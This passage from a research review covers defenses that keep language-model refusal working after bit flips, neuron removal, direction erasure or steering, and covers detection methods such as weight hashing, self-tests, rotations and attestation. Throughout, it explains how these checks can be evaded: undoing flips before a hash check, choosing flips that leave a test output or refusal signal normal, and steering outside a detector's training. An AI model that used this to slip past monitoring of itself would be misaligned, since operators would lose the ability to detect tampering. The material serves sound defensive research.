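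The researchers tested the retrained models by removing more and more of the attention heads that contributed most along the refusal direction. Harmful answers increased much more slowly than in the original models. However, removing about 200 heads made the original models' replies very short or incoherent, which limits the comparison. Four prompt-based attacks, which had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time on the original models, succeeded at most 2% of the time on the retrained Llama and Qwen models and up to 21% of the time on the retrained Qwen2.

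This training had only small side effects. Across seven tests of ordinary ability, the largest drop was 2.5 percentage points. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

The main comparison is between the retrained models and the originals. Training a copy on the same requests with all its heads on would have shown how much of the gain came from switching heads off and how much from the extra safety training.

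### Freezing neurons or switching them off

SafeNeuron, a 2026 method, finds neurons linked to safety, freezes their weights and trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers, so that other neurons learn refusal too. Wei and colleagues had frozen weights for a different purpose, to stop later training from damaging refusal.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, compared SafeNeuron with ordinary safety training and with a method of their own. They removed located safety neurons from each model and then gave it 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share that each model answered:

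| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | Xie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 56% | 44% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% | 65% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 78% | 58% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 81% | 18% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67% | 42% | 36% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 8B | 71% | 45% | 17% | 2% |

With no neurons removed, the SafeNeuron models answered at most 1% of the requests. With the neurons removed, SafeNeuron's advantage over ordinary safety training ranged from 64 points in the largest Qwen model to almost nothing in Llama-3.2-3B, where ordinary training had already solved most of the problem. SafeNeuron changed accuracy on school mathematics by between −2.7 and +2.3 points. The comparison doesn't count wrongly refused requests, so it doesn't show whether the SafeNeuron models became too cautious.

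Freezing may have produced only modest results because a frozen neuron still contributes to the model's output during training. If it already makes the model refuse, the other neurons have little error to learn from. Xie and colleagues instead switched off the 8,000 neurons that contributed most to refusal, along with a random 15% of the rest, so that refusal wouldn't come to depend on another small group. They ran SafeNeuron with its published settings, without retuning it, which may have put it at a disadvantage against their method.

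Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, also switched off neurons they had located, using only about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They tested ten model configurations. With safety neurons removed, the original models answered between 80 and 279 of 313 harmful requests, and the retrained ones answered between 1 and 44. In another test, they removed increasing numbers of neurons, and attack success stayed below 6% throughout. Removing 10% of the neurons from Qwen2.5-3B made all its output unusable, so the model became incoherent before it started complying, which is what a developer would want. Scores on ordinary tasks mostly held up, with the largest losses in Gemma.

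*NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a similar method for use when developers fine-tune a model for a new task.

### Removing neurons in stages

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) switch off the located neurons in stages. They argue that switching them all off at once leaves a damaged model that has to relearn refusal almost from nothing. They rank the neurons by apparent importance for safety and switch off the top fifth. They then train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, switching off another fifth every 200 steps. They restore all the neurons when training ends.

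The method was tested on four models. The scores below, averaged over 313 requests, measure how specific and convincing the harmful answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the score before and after retraining.

| Model | Neurons removed, chosen by the method used in training | Neurons removed, chosen by another method | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
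| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

(The first column of scores takes the worst result for each request over five rounds of removal, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.)

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko checked how much ordinary training contributes. In Gemma-2-2B, the same training with no neurons removed lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52. Removing random neurons during training gave 0.50, removing all the located neurons at the start gave 0.38, and removing them in stages gave 0.23. Ordinary training accounts for about 40% of the improvement seen with staged removal. The rest comes from removing the located neurons and doing so gradually.

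The retrained models wrongly refused 1% to 4% of 100 harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python program, compared with 2% to 5% for the original models. The training data included other questions from the same collection, so the retrained models might wrongly refuse unfamiliar ones more often. Most scores on ordinary tasks changed by less than 3 points. The largest drop was 3.7 points, for Llama-3-8B on science questions, and TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points in all four models.

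### Removing directions instead of neurons

Standard models already have several directions that control refusal, but removing any one of them is enough to stop it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to train models so that the remaining directions keep refusal working when one is removed. They found a refusal direction, erased it from the activations and trained the model to refuse without it. Then they found a new direction in the retrained model, erased both and trained again, for ten rounds in all.

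Erasing the earlier directions made a large difference in Llama-3-8B. With all ten directions removed, the retrained model still answered only 1% of harmful requests, compared with 97% for a variant in which each round erased only the newest direction. Many of the variant's directions could also trigger refusal when added, but they evidently depended on one another.

The 1% comes from removing the same directions that were removed during training. A harder test is to find a new direction in the finished model and remove that. Coalson and Hong did this for four models, using two methods to find the direction. On average, the original models then answered 75% of harmful requests, and the retrained ones answered 2.5%. The worst case was Llama-3-8B, where removing one of the two directions still led the retrained model to give harmful answers to 17% of requests.

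Their method makes models wrongly refuse harmless requests noticeably more often. They report that the retrained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, but this average includes ordinary requests that models rarely refuse. On the 50 harmless questions that only sound dangerous, wrong refusals rose from about 8% to 20% across five models. They rose from 28% to 54% in Llama 2 7B and from none to 24% in Gemma 2 9B.

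A model can resist the removal of a direction without redundancy. Coalson and Hong also tested a simpler defense, which trains a model on replies that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. In three of the four models, it came within about 3 points of their own method when a direction was removed. But those three models wrongly refused 60% to 74% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The fourth, Gemma 2 9B, refused none of those questions but answered 32.5% of harmful requests after a direction was removed. Four models are too few to be sure, but a model that refuses almost anything suspicious may be harder to stop from refusing. Any study that claims redundancy should therefore also report how often the model refuses harmless questions.

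### Training against small random changes

Liu, Wu and colleagues, who measured how noise and compression weaken refusal in Llama-3-8B, also proposed a remedy. Their method doesn't switch anything off. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, they add a few steps of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to improve the weights w from measurements at nearby points. It adds a small random change βv to all the weights at once and measures the error f, then does the same with the change subtracted. The estimated slope is

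[f(w + βv) − f(w − βv)] / 2β × v,

and the weights move in the opposite direction. Because every measurement uses disturbed weights, the steps reduce the average error across a small neighborhood of weights, instead of only at the current point. The team limits the steps to the layers where noise and compression do the most harm to refusal.

The table gives the attack success rate in Llama-3-8B according to the HarmBench classifier:

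| Change to the model | Original | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Heavy weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Most of the reduction in attack success came from ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order steps reduced it by a further 0 to 2.3 points, although with another grader, Llama Guard 3, the gain for 4-bit weights and activations was 7.3 points. The zeroth-order steps do seem to be better than more ordinary training. In a version without layer selection, ten zeroth-order steps lowered attack success more than ten further ordinary steps did.

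The zeroth-order steps took about two and a half minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the ordinary training, and barely affected accuracy on ordinary tasks. The team also reports improvements in Qwen2 7B. The team didn't measure whether the models refused more harmless requests, as can happen after ordinary safety training.

### Whether the protection carries over to other changes

A developer can't know how someone will alter a model, so a defense is much more useful if it also works against changes it wasn't trained on. There is good evidence that protection can carry over between removing neurons and removing directions. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained models with neurons removed, and those models also resisted the removal of a refusal direction.

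Coalson and Hong tested the reverse. They trained with directions removed, then removed safety-related weights using the procedure of Wei and colleagues. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% with less than an 8% drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks. The retrained models needed a drop of about 19% before any of them passed 85%. Removing weights could therefore still break refusal, but it did more damage to the rest of the model. (They scored this test by looking for refusal phrases, so some of the apparent successes may be nonsense.)

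A defense that protects against one way of choosing which neurons to remove doesn't always protect against another. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested an older defense called Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to divert the internal states that lead to harmful answers. In Llama-3-8B, it cut the score from 0.81 to 0.16 against one neuron-removal method but only from 0.84 to 0.79 against another.

Coalson and Hong found a similar gap when they wrote the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Their retrained Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time, although the other retrained models did so less often.

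None of these studies reports a test with bit flips, and there is reason to doubt that the protection would extend to them. Removing a component only takes away its contribution, whereas a bit flip can make the component contribute a large, wrong value. Suppose five components each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 2. Removing any three of them leaves a total of 2, so the model still refuses. But if an error makes one component contribute −10, the total falls to −6 and the model doesn't refuse, even though the other four components still work.

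Extra refusal directions may not help much against bit flips, since the flips that Coalson and colleagues examined in one model left the existing direction largely intact. Steering activations away from refusal is a harder test than erasing a direction, because erasing sets that part of the activations to zero, while steering can make it strongly negative. Ying and colleagues say they tested the removal of neurons, not arbitrary changes to directions.

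Zeroth-order training may look closer to bit flips because it disturbs the weights directly. But it makes tiny changes to many weights, and a flip in the top exponent bit can move one weight by thousands. Its mathematical justification also concerns the average effect of random noise, and an attacker looks for an unusually harmful change. (Rotating the weights, a different defense, aims at bit flips more directly.)

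A fair test would flip bits in a model trained for redundancy and in a copy given the same amount of ordinary safety training, with a new search for the bits to flip in each. If the redundant model needed many more flips before it complied, or lost much more of its ordinary ability by then, the protection would have carried over to bit flips.

### Attackers who plan for the defense

A defense can look strong simply because the attack was designed for the original model. Most of these teams avoided the simplest version of this mistake. Ying and colleagues selected the neurons again on the retrained model, without access to the list used in training. Coalson and Hong optimized three of their six prompt-based attacks directly against each defended model, as well as looking for new directions. Huang and colleagues ranked the attention heads again after training. (One column of their results has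 the heading "Adaptive", but this is the name of an existing prompt-based attack and doesn't mean that the attacker knew about their defense.)

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also increased the rounds of neuron removal from 5 to 15, which removed about 15% of the neurons in the affected layers. The defended models' scores rose from a range of 0.11 to 0.33 to a range of 0.25 to 0.39, still well below the 0.71 to 0.81 that undefended models reached after five rounds.

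These tests are useful, but they mostly repeat known attacks on a new target. An attacker who understood the defense might design a different attack. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested only noise and compression, not deliberate attacks.

Both neuron-removal studies also assume that the attacker won't retrain the model. That is a large assumption for open models, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. Wei and colleagues found that even a little ordinary fine-tuning can remove most refusals. Redundancy is more relevant to an attacker who can make only a few changes, such as a tenant using Rowhammer, but nobody has tested that case.

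### Redundancy and single points of failure

The controlled comparisons are the strongest evidence that redundancy helps, because extra safety training alone can't explain their results. Training Gemma-2-2B without the located neurons protected it much better than the same training with random neurons missing. In Llama-3-8B, erasing all the earlier directions made the difference between 97% and 1%.

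Kazemi and colleagues found single neurons that could disable refusal in models with up to 70 billion parameters. This shows that size alone doesn't give a model working backups. It doesn't show that redundancy fails, because those models hadn't been trained to make refusal depend on more of the model. Their method also sets a neuron to a chosen value, which is harder to withstand than the removals used in training because the neuron keeps sending a misleading signal.

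The largest models these teams retrained have about 14 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the training removes single points of failure from a model five times that size, or from the much larger models that leading companies run. Coalson and Hong add that their method may not apply directly to models that reason in writing, because those models may refuse through different mechanisms.

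## Detecting and correcting altered weights and activations

Redundancy training is meant to keep a model refusing after someone has altered it. An operator can also look for the alteration, or limit the damage it does, without retraining the model. The available defenses work in four ways, and each has gaps.

| Defense | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity checks | Compare the weights in memory with a trusted record | Changes to activations, prompts or code, and changes that someone undoes before the next check |
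| Limits and transformations | Reduce the effect of very large errors | Harmful changes that stay within the normal range |
| Monitoring | Looks for abnormal activations or harmful answers | Faults that leave the monitored signal normal |
| Hardware attestation | Gives signed proof of what is running | Changes after the last measurement, and flaws in approved software |

### Hashing the weights in memory

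A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing even one bit gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to alter data so that it keeps its original fingerprint. An operator can hash a trusted model's weights just after loading them, keep the result where an attacker can't change it, and hash the weights again at regular intervals. If the fingerprints differ, at least one bit has changed, and the operator can detect this without knowing which bits matter for refusal.

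Frequent checks can be cheap because graphics cards read their own memory very quickly. Take a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights and hardware that reads 2 terabytes per second:

- 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB
- 140 GB ÷ 2,000 GB per second = 0.07 seconds
- 0.07 seconds ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 0.1%

Reading all the weights once a minute would therefore take about 0.1% of each minute. This estimate omits the hash calculation, which could take longer than the reading. If the whole check took ten times as long, it would use about 1% of each minute, though it might delay some users' requests by 0.7 seconds. The estimate also assumes that the weights stay on the graphics card. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put the speed of the connection to the main processor at 32 GB per second. Moving 140 GB at that speed takes 4.4 seconds,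 or about 7% of each minute.

The check covers only the weights, so it would miss changes to the card's matrix multiplication code like those in the GPUBreach experiments.

Tampering also goes undetected until the next check, so if an attacker flips bits just after one check, the altered model can answer requests for almost a minute. An intruder who can write freely to memory could restore the original weights before the next check and avoid detection. This would be harder with Rowhammer, because a vulnerable memory cell may flip in only one direction. A check every minute is therefore a much better defense against a tenant on a shared card than against someone who controls the server.

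Spoczynski and Melara at Intel propose hashing models on the graphics card. Usually, the main processor hashes a model and then sends it to the card, so an attacker can alter the weights after the check but before the model runs. Hashing on the card removes that gap and avoids a slow transfer. Their design divides the model into chunks, hashes each one, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. If a developer fine-tunes only a few layers, the system can reuse the hashes of the rest.

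Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU and would take seconds on a GPU. They support this mainly with arguments about memory speed, so these times are best treated as plausible estimates rather than measurements. Someone could also get around the check in their example code by swapping the model file after it is hashed, because the code reads the file a second time to load the model.

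### Protecting some weights or all of them

A hash can detect a change but can't repair it. Error-correcting codes can do both, but they need extra storage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, estimates that one check byte for every eight bytes of data would add about 0.9 GB to a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights. The paper proposes protecting only the 3.1% to 5.3% of weights its tests identified as most important.

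*SANAI* (2026) avoids most of the extra storage by embedding the check bits, which depend on a secret key, in the weights themselves. In one test, 160 chosen bit flips cut the general-knowledge score of Llama 3 8B from 70% to 37%, and the method then detected the tampering and restored the exact original weights. It also repaired the damage from every attack in 20 trials on a much smaller model, with up to 100 flips. Like ECC in memory hardware, it fails if too many errors fall in the same protected group.

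Partial protection works only if it covers the weights that attacks target. When *SANAI* chose weights by size, it missed these, and the model collapsed as if it had no defense. Using gradients to choose the weights worked once the protection covered 10% of them.

Different localization methods select different components, so a developer who wants to protect refusal can't rely on interpretability to choose which weights to check. It is safer to check them all, since reading every weight takes so little time.

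### Using the model to test itself

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's weights by running the model on a fixed test text and comparing the last layer's output with a record made when the model was sound. If the two differ, something has changed. The record takes up less than a kilobyte, and the test can also reveal errors in arithmetic or temporary storage, which a hash of the weights can't detect.

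The researchers tested this on ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using 500,000 random single-bit flips in each. A longer test text exercises more of the model but takes longer to process:

| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The running times assume a check after every user request. The paper's abstract says that the method detects more than 94% of single bit flips. That is about the average detection rate for 200 tokens, but the rate was lower for five of the ten models. The missed flips were mostly in the least significant bits and did not meaningfully affect how well the models predicted text.

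Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested their method against attacks on refusal from Coalson and colleagues and from their own group, using 5 to 25 bit flips. It detected and repaired all of them in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B. Detecting them all is unsurprising, because the method caught 97.1% of single random flips in that model. If each of five flips independently had a 2.9% chance of going unnoticed, all five would go unnoticed about once in 50 million attempts.

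None of those attacks tried to avoid detection. An attacker who knew the test text could look for flips that remove refusal but leave the model's output on that text unchanged. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) criticizes the method for this reason and adds that a single text may not activate every neuron. Keeping the text secret and changing it regularly would make it harder for an attacker to plan around.

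Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that less frequent checks would also be safe, because Rowhammer attacks are slow. They cite the GPUHammer experiments, where producing a useful bit flip took about 30 hours per memory bank. GPUThor has since weakened this argument by taking over a computer in about a minute with ECC off.

Another kind of check detects arithmetic errors. Suppose a layer multiplies an input of 4 by two weights, 2 and 3. The outputs, 8 and 12, should add up to 4 × 5 = 20, because the weights add up to 5. If a calculation error turns the 8 into a 9, the totals no longer match. But if a bit flip has already changed the stored 2 to a 6, the check misses the change, because the outputs are 24 and 12 and their total matches 4 × 9 = 36.

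Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use checks of this type in *ReaLM*, adding less than 2% to the chip's area and power use. They assume that the hardware has read the weights correctly from memory, so the checks don't address Rowhammer.

### Finding and repairing the damage

The simplest repair is to reload the model from a clean file, but this can be slow for a large model or a device with a poor connection. LM-Fix instead stores extra data about each layer, which takes 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model. When a check fails, it finds the affected rows and columns of the weight matrix and solves equations to recover the original values. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times faster than a full reload.

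Karamat and colleagues studied repair with and without a clean copy of the model. With a clean copy, they run both models on the same text, look for the first layer where the activations differ, and compare only the weights in that area. In their example, this cuts the number of comparisons from 1.88 billion to about 17 million. Copying the correct weights back restored full accuracy in every case they tested.

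Without a clean copy, they make each layer's contribution slightly stronger and then slightly weaker, and measure how much the model's errors change. A layer with a badly corrupted weight reacts much more than the others. They then switch off that whole layer:

| Model | Original accuracy | After one flip | After switching off the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

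Karamat and colleagues describe this as recovering at least 80% of the lost performance. But the test had four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The repaired 3B model scores 26 points above guessing and the original scored 36 points above, so the repaired model has 72% of the original's margin over guessing.

The experiments didn't test refusal, and the method that works without a clean copy may not protect it, for two reasons. First, the method looks for layers that greatly affect the model's errors on general-knowledge questions, but the flips that remove refusal leave ordinary accuracy mostly intact. Second, switching off a layer could itself weaken refusal, since removing much smaller parts of a model has done so. An operator who repairs a model this way should test its refusals before using it again.

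A bad repair can do more harm than the fault. In tests by Liu and Chen, an older defense called RADAR detected corrupted groups of weights and suppressed them. When errors were spread thinly through the whole model, RADAR suppressed so many groups that all four models failed in every trial. Without any defense, at most 3.4% of trials failed.

### Limiting the effect of large errors

Some defenses try to keep any single error from having a large effect, rather than looking for changed weights. Coalson and colleagues tested a simple version that forces the weights in each layer back into their original range. This cut the average attack success rate from 87.2% to 9.6%, about the same as the 9.4% for unaltered models. But an attacker who planned for the defense by keeping each changed weight within the range raised the rate to 70.2%.

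Reformatting the user's prompt made the original flips ineffective, but attackers who planned for the new format overcame this defense too. An adaptive attack reached a success rate of 86.0% against models given extra fine-tuning as a defense.

Limiting activations instead of weights had no effect on the attack. Coalson and colleagues think this is because some activations in language models are normally very large, so the limits have to be wide, and even a greatly changed weight doesn't push activations past them.

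*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports the same failure in six image classifiers, but for a different reason. The classifiers' 8-bit arithmetic already confined activations to a fixed range, and in 91% of the layers the defense's limits matched that range exactly. Stricter limits substantially reduced the attack's success in only one of the six classifiers, from 89.8% to 66.5%.

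*Rotated Robustness* takes another approach. Since errors do the most damage in weights that multiply unusually large activations, Liu and Chen spread each of those activations across many dimensions before the multiplication. If x is the list of activations, W the weight matrix and Q a rotation, then

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW),

because a rotation followed by its reverse, QQᵀ, changes nothing. The model stores QᵀW in place of W and applies Q to the activations as it runs. Apart from small rounding differences, the output is the same.

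For example, one activation in Llama 2 7B reaches about 9.4. When the rotation spreads it evenly over 4,096 dimensions, it contributes 9.4/√4,096, or about 0.15, to each. The same error in one weight then has a much smaller effect on the output.

Liu and Chen tested the rotation against random flips in 1,000 trials on each of four models and saw no severe failures. The improvement is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where 3.4% of trials failed severely without the rotation. In the other three models, only one or two trials in 1,000 had failed without it, so seeing none could be chance. But the worst results in those models were also far milder with the rotation, which is better evidence that it helped.

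Undefended models had failed after 2 to 18 chosen flips. With the rotation, two small models failed after 79 and 99 flips, and the other six did not fail within the 100 flips tested. QuaRot, a general-purpose rotation that other researchers developed to make compression more accurate, did about as well on the five largest models. Some compressed models may therefore already have part of this protection.

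The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the exact rotation and wants to reproduce a failure that a single bit flip causes in the undefended model. This took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes, depending on the model. They say other attacks might need fewer changes, because an attacker could look for a different weakness in the rotated model.

On an Nvidia H200 card, the defense slowed prompt processing by 5.2% to 14.1% and the generation of each token by 0.5% to 9.8%. It increased storage by less than 0.6%. It protects only the main 8-bit weights, so an attacker could still target other stored numbers, including the scaling factors that convert the 8-bit values to their real size.

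It is unknown whether the rotation protects refusal. Liu and Chen measured how well the models predicted text and answered ordinary questions. The flips that Coalson and colleagues used to remove refusal do little harm to either ability, so these flips may not work through the kind of error that the rotation suppresses.

### Monitoring activations and answers

An operator could monitor the refusal direction by recording how far a model's activations normally lie along it during harmful requests, then raising an alarm if they fall well below that level. This should catch someone who erases the direction.

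But a monitor like this could miss bit flips. The flips that Coalson and colleagues examined in Vicuna 13B left the refusal direction largely intact, so the monitor would have detected a normal refusal signal while the model wrote a harmful answer.

An operator might be able to treat this mismatch as a warning sign. If the activations lie far along the refusal direction but the model doesn't refuse, a later step in the model may be damaged. Nobody has tested this check on models with flipped bits, and it would probably cause false alarms on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

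Monitoring the model's answers is more direct, because it doesn't depend on how the fault works. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest regularly giving a model tasks with known answers. For refusal, these could be harmful requests it should decline. Even ten requests would probably reveal flips like those that made Llama 2 7B comply, because the original model would answer about 1.3% of them on average and the altered one almost 90%. The test could still miss a change that affects only a few chosen subjects.

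A separate filter can also check every answer before it reaches the user. It should preferably run on different hardware, since an attacker who can corrupt the main model may be able to corrupt a filter stored in the same memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* reports such a case with image classifiers. After 20 bit flips in each model, the checking model's false-positive rate was above 96%, which made its alarms useless.

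### Models that notice steering

*Steering Awareness* trained seven open models to detect steering vectors added to their activations and name the concept each vector represented. On concepts that weren't in the training data, the models detected between 43.3% and 95.5% of the vectors, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs. Before the training, none had detected more than about 8%.

The models detected vectors that pointed in directions similar to those in their training, but missed nearly all the vectors that other methods had produced in very different directions. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by choosing a direction unlike those in training. The experiment did not include changes to weights.

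Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. When they steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards compliance with harmful requests, the trained version complied 32 to 36 points more often than the original. Part of that gap existed without steering, because the training had weakened refusal.

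The training can also badly damage other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training at 90% strength raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection, but that is still a very large loss to accept for detection alone. An external program that checks the model's activations for unexpected changes would avoid this damage.

### Steering a model back to safe behavior

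Operators can use steering to correct a model, just as attackers can use it to weaken one. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers. Their two main methods push a token's activations across a threshold on this direction only if they are not already on the honest side.

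One test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that someone had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it with a direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with the other, so the direction still worked after the weights had changed. Both scores are well above the original 56.3%, so the steering made the model more honest than it had been before the fine-tuning.

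Whether the same approach would restore refusal after a bit flip depends on how the flip disables refusal. A stronger push along the refusal direction could overcome a competing signal to answer, but it may do little if the flip has broken a later step. Herbster and colleagues list refusal as a subject for future work.

One of their two steering methods also made Llama worse at general tasks when used to steer it towards honesty, because the activations for much ordinary text fell near or below the threshold. Since steering for unrelated purposes can weaken refusal, an operator would also need to test whether a corrective vector does so.

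*CounterSteer* (2026) tests steering as a way to stop agents from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The attackers knew about the defense and kept refining their instructions, but they succeeded only about a quarter as often as they did against undefended models, while defenses based on prompts failed. The steering worked well when attackers tried to make the agent use the wrong tool, and less well when they changed only the details of a legitimate action. These attackers could change only what the agent read, whereas someone who controls the software that runs the model could switch the steering off.

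### Proof of what is running

An intruder who controls a server could also defeat most of the other defenses by replacing the stored fingerprint, altering the checking program or making it report that nothing has changed. In hardware attestation, a part of the hardware that the server's ordinary software can't change hashes the software when it starts, then signs the hash with a secret key. A customer can then use another computer to verify the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved version.

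The signature is evidence only of what the hardware measured and when. A measurement at startup can't reveal a bit that flips an hour later. To detect later changes, the system has to keep hashing the weights and signing the new results.

In 2025, Spoczynski and Melara listed combining attestation with their checks on the graphics card as a future capability that depended on an Intel technology for extending a processor's protected area to other devices. They assume that the card is trustworthy and warn that attackers might evade attestation by altering built-in software or stealing the signing keys.

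*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a way to verify the computation behind an answer, so that a customer doesn't have to rely on an earlier check. It considers an attacker who can alter the weights, activations or prompts on the server but can't break the cryptography. In principle, the method could reveal tampering that lasted for only one request.

Attestation and verified computation can show only that the approved model ran as expected. If the developer approved a version in which compression or steering had already weakened refusal, the proof would still be valid.
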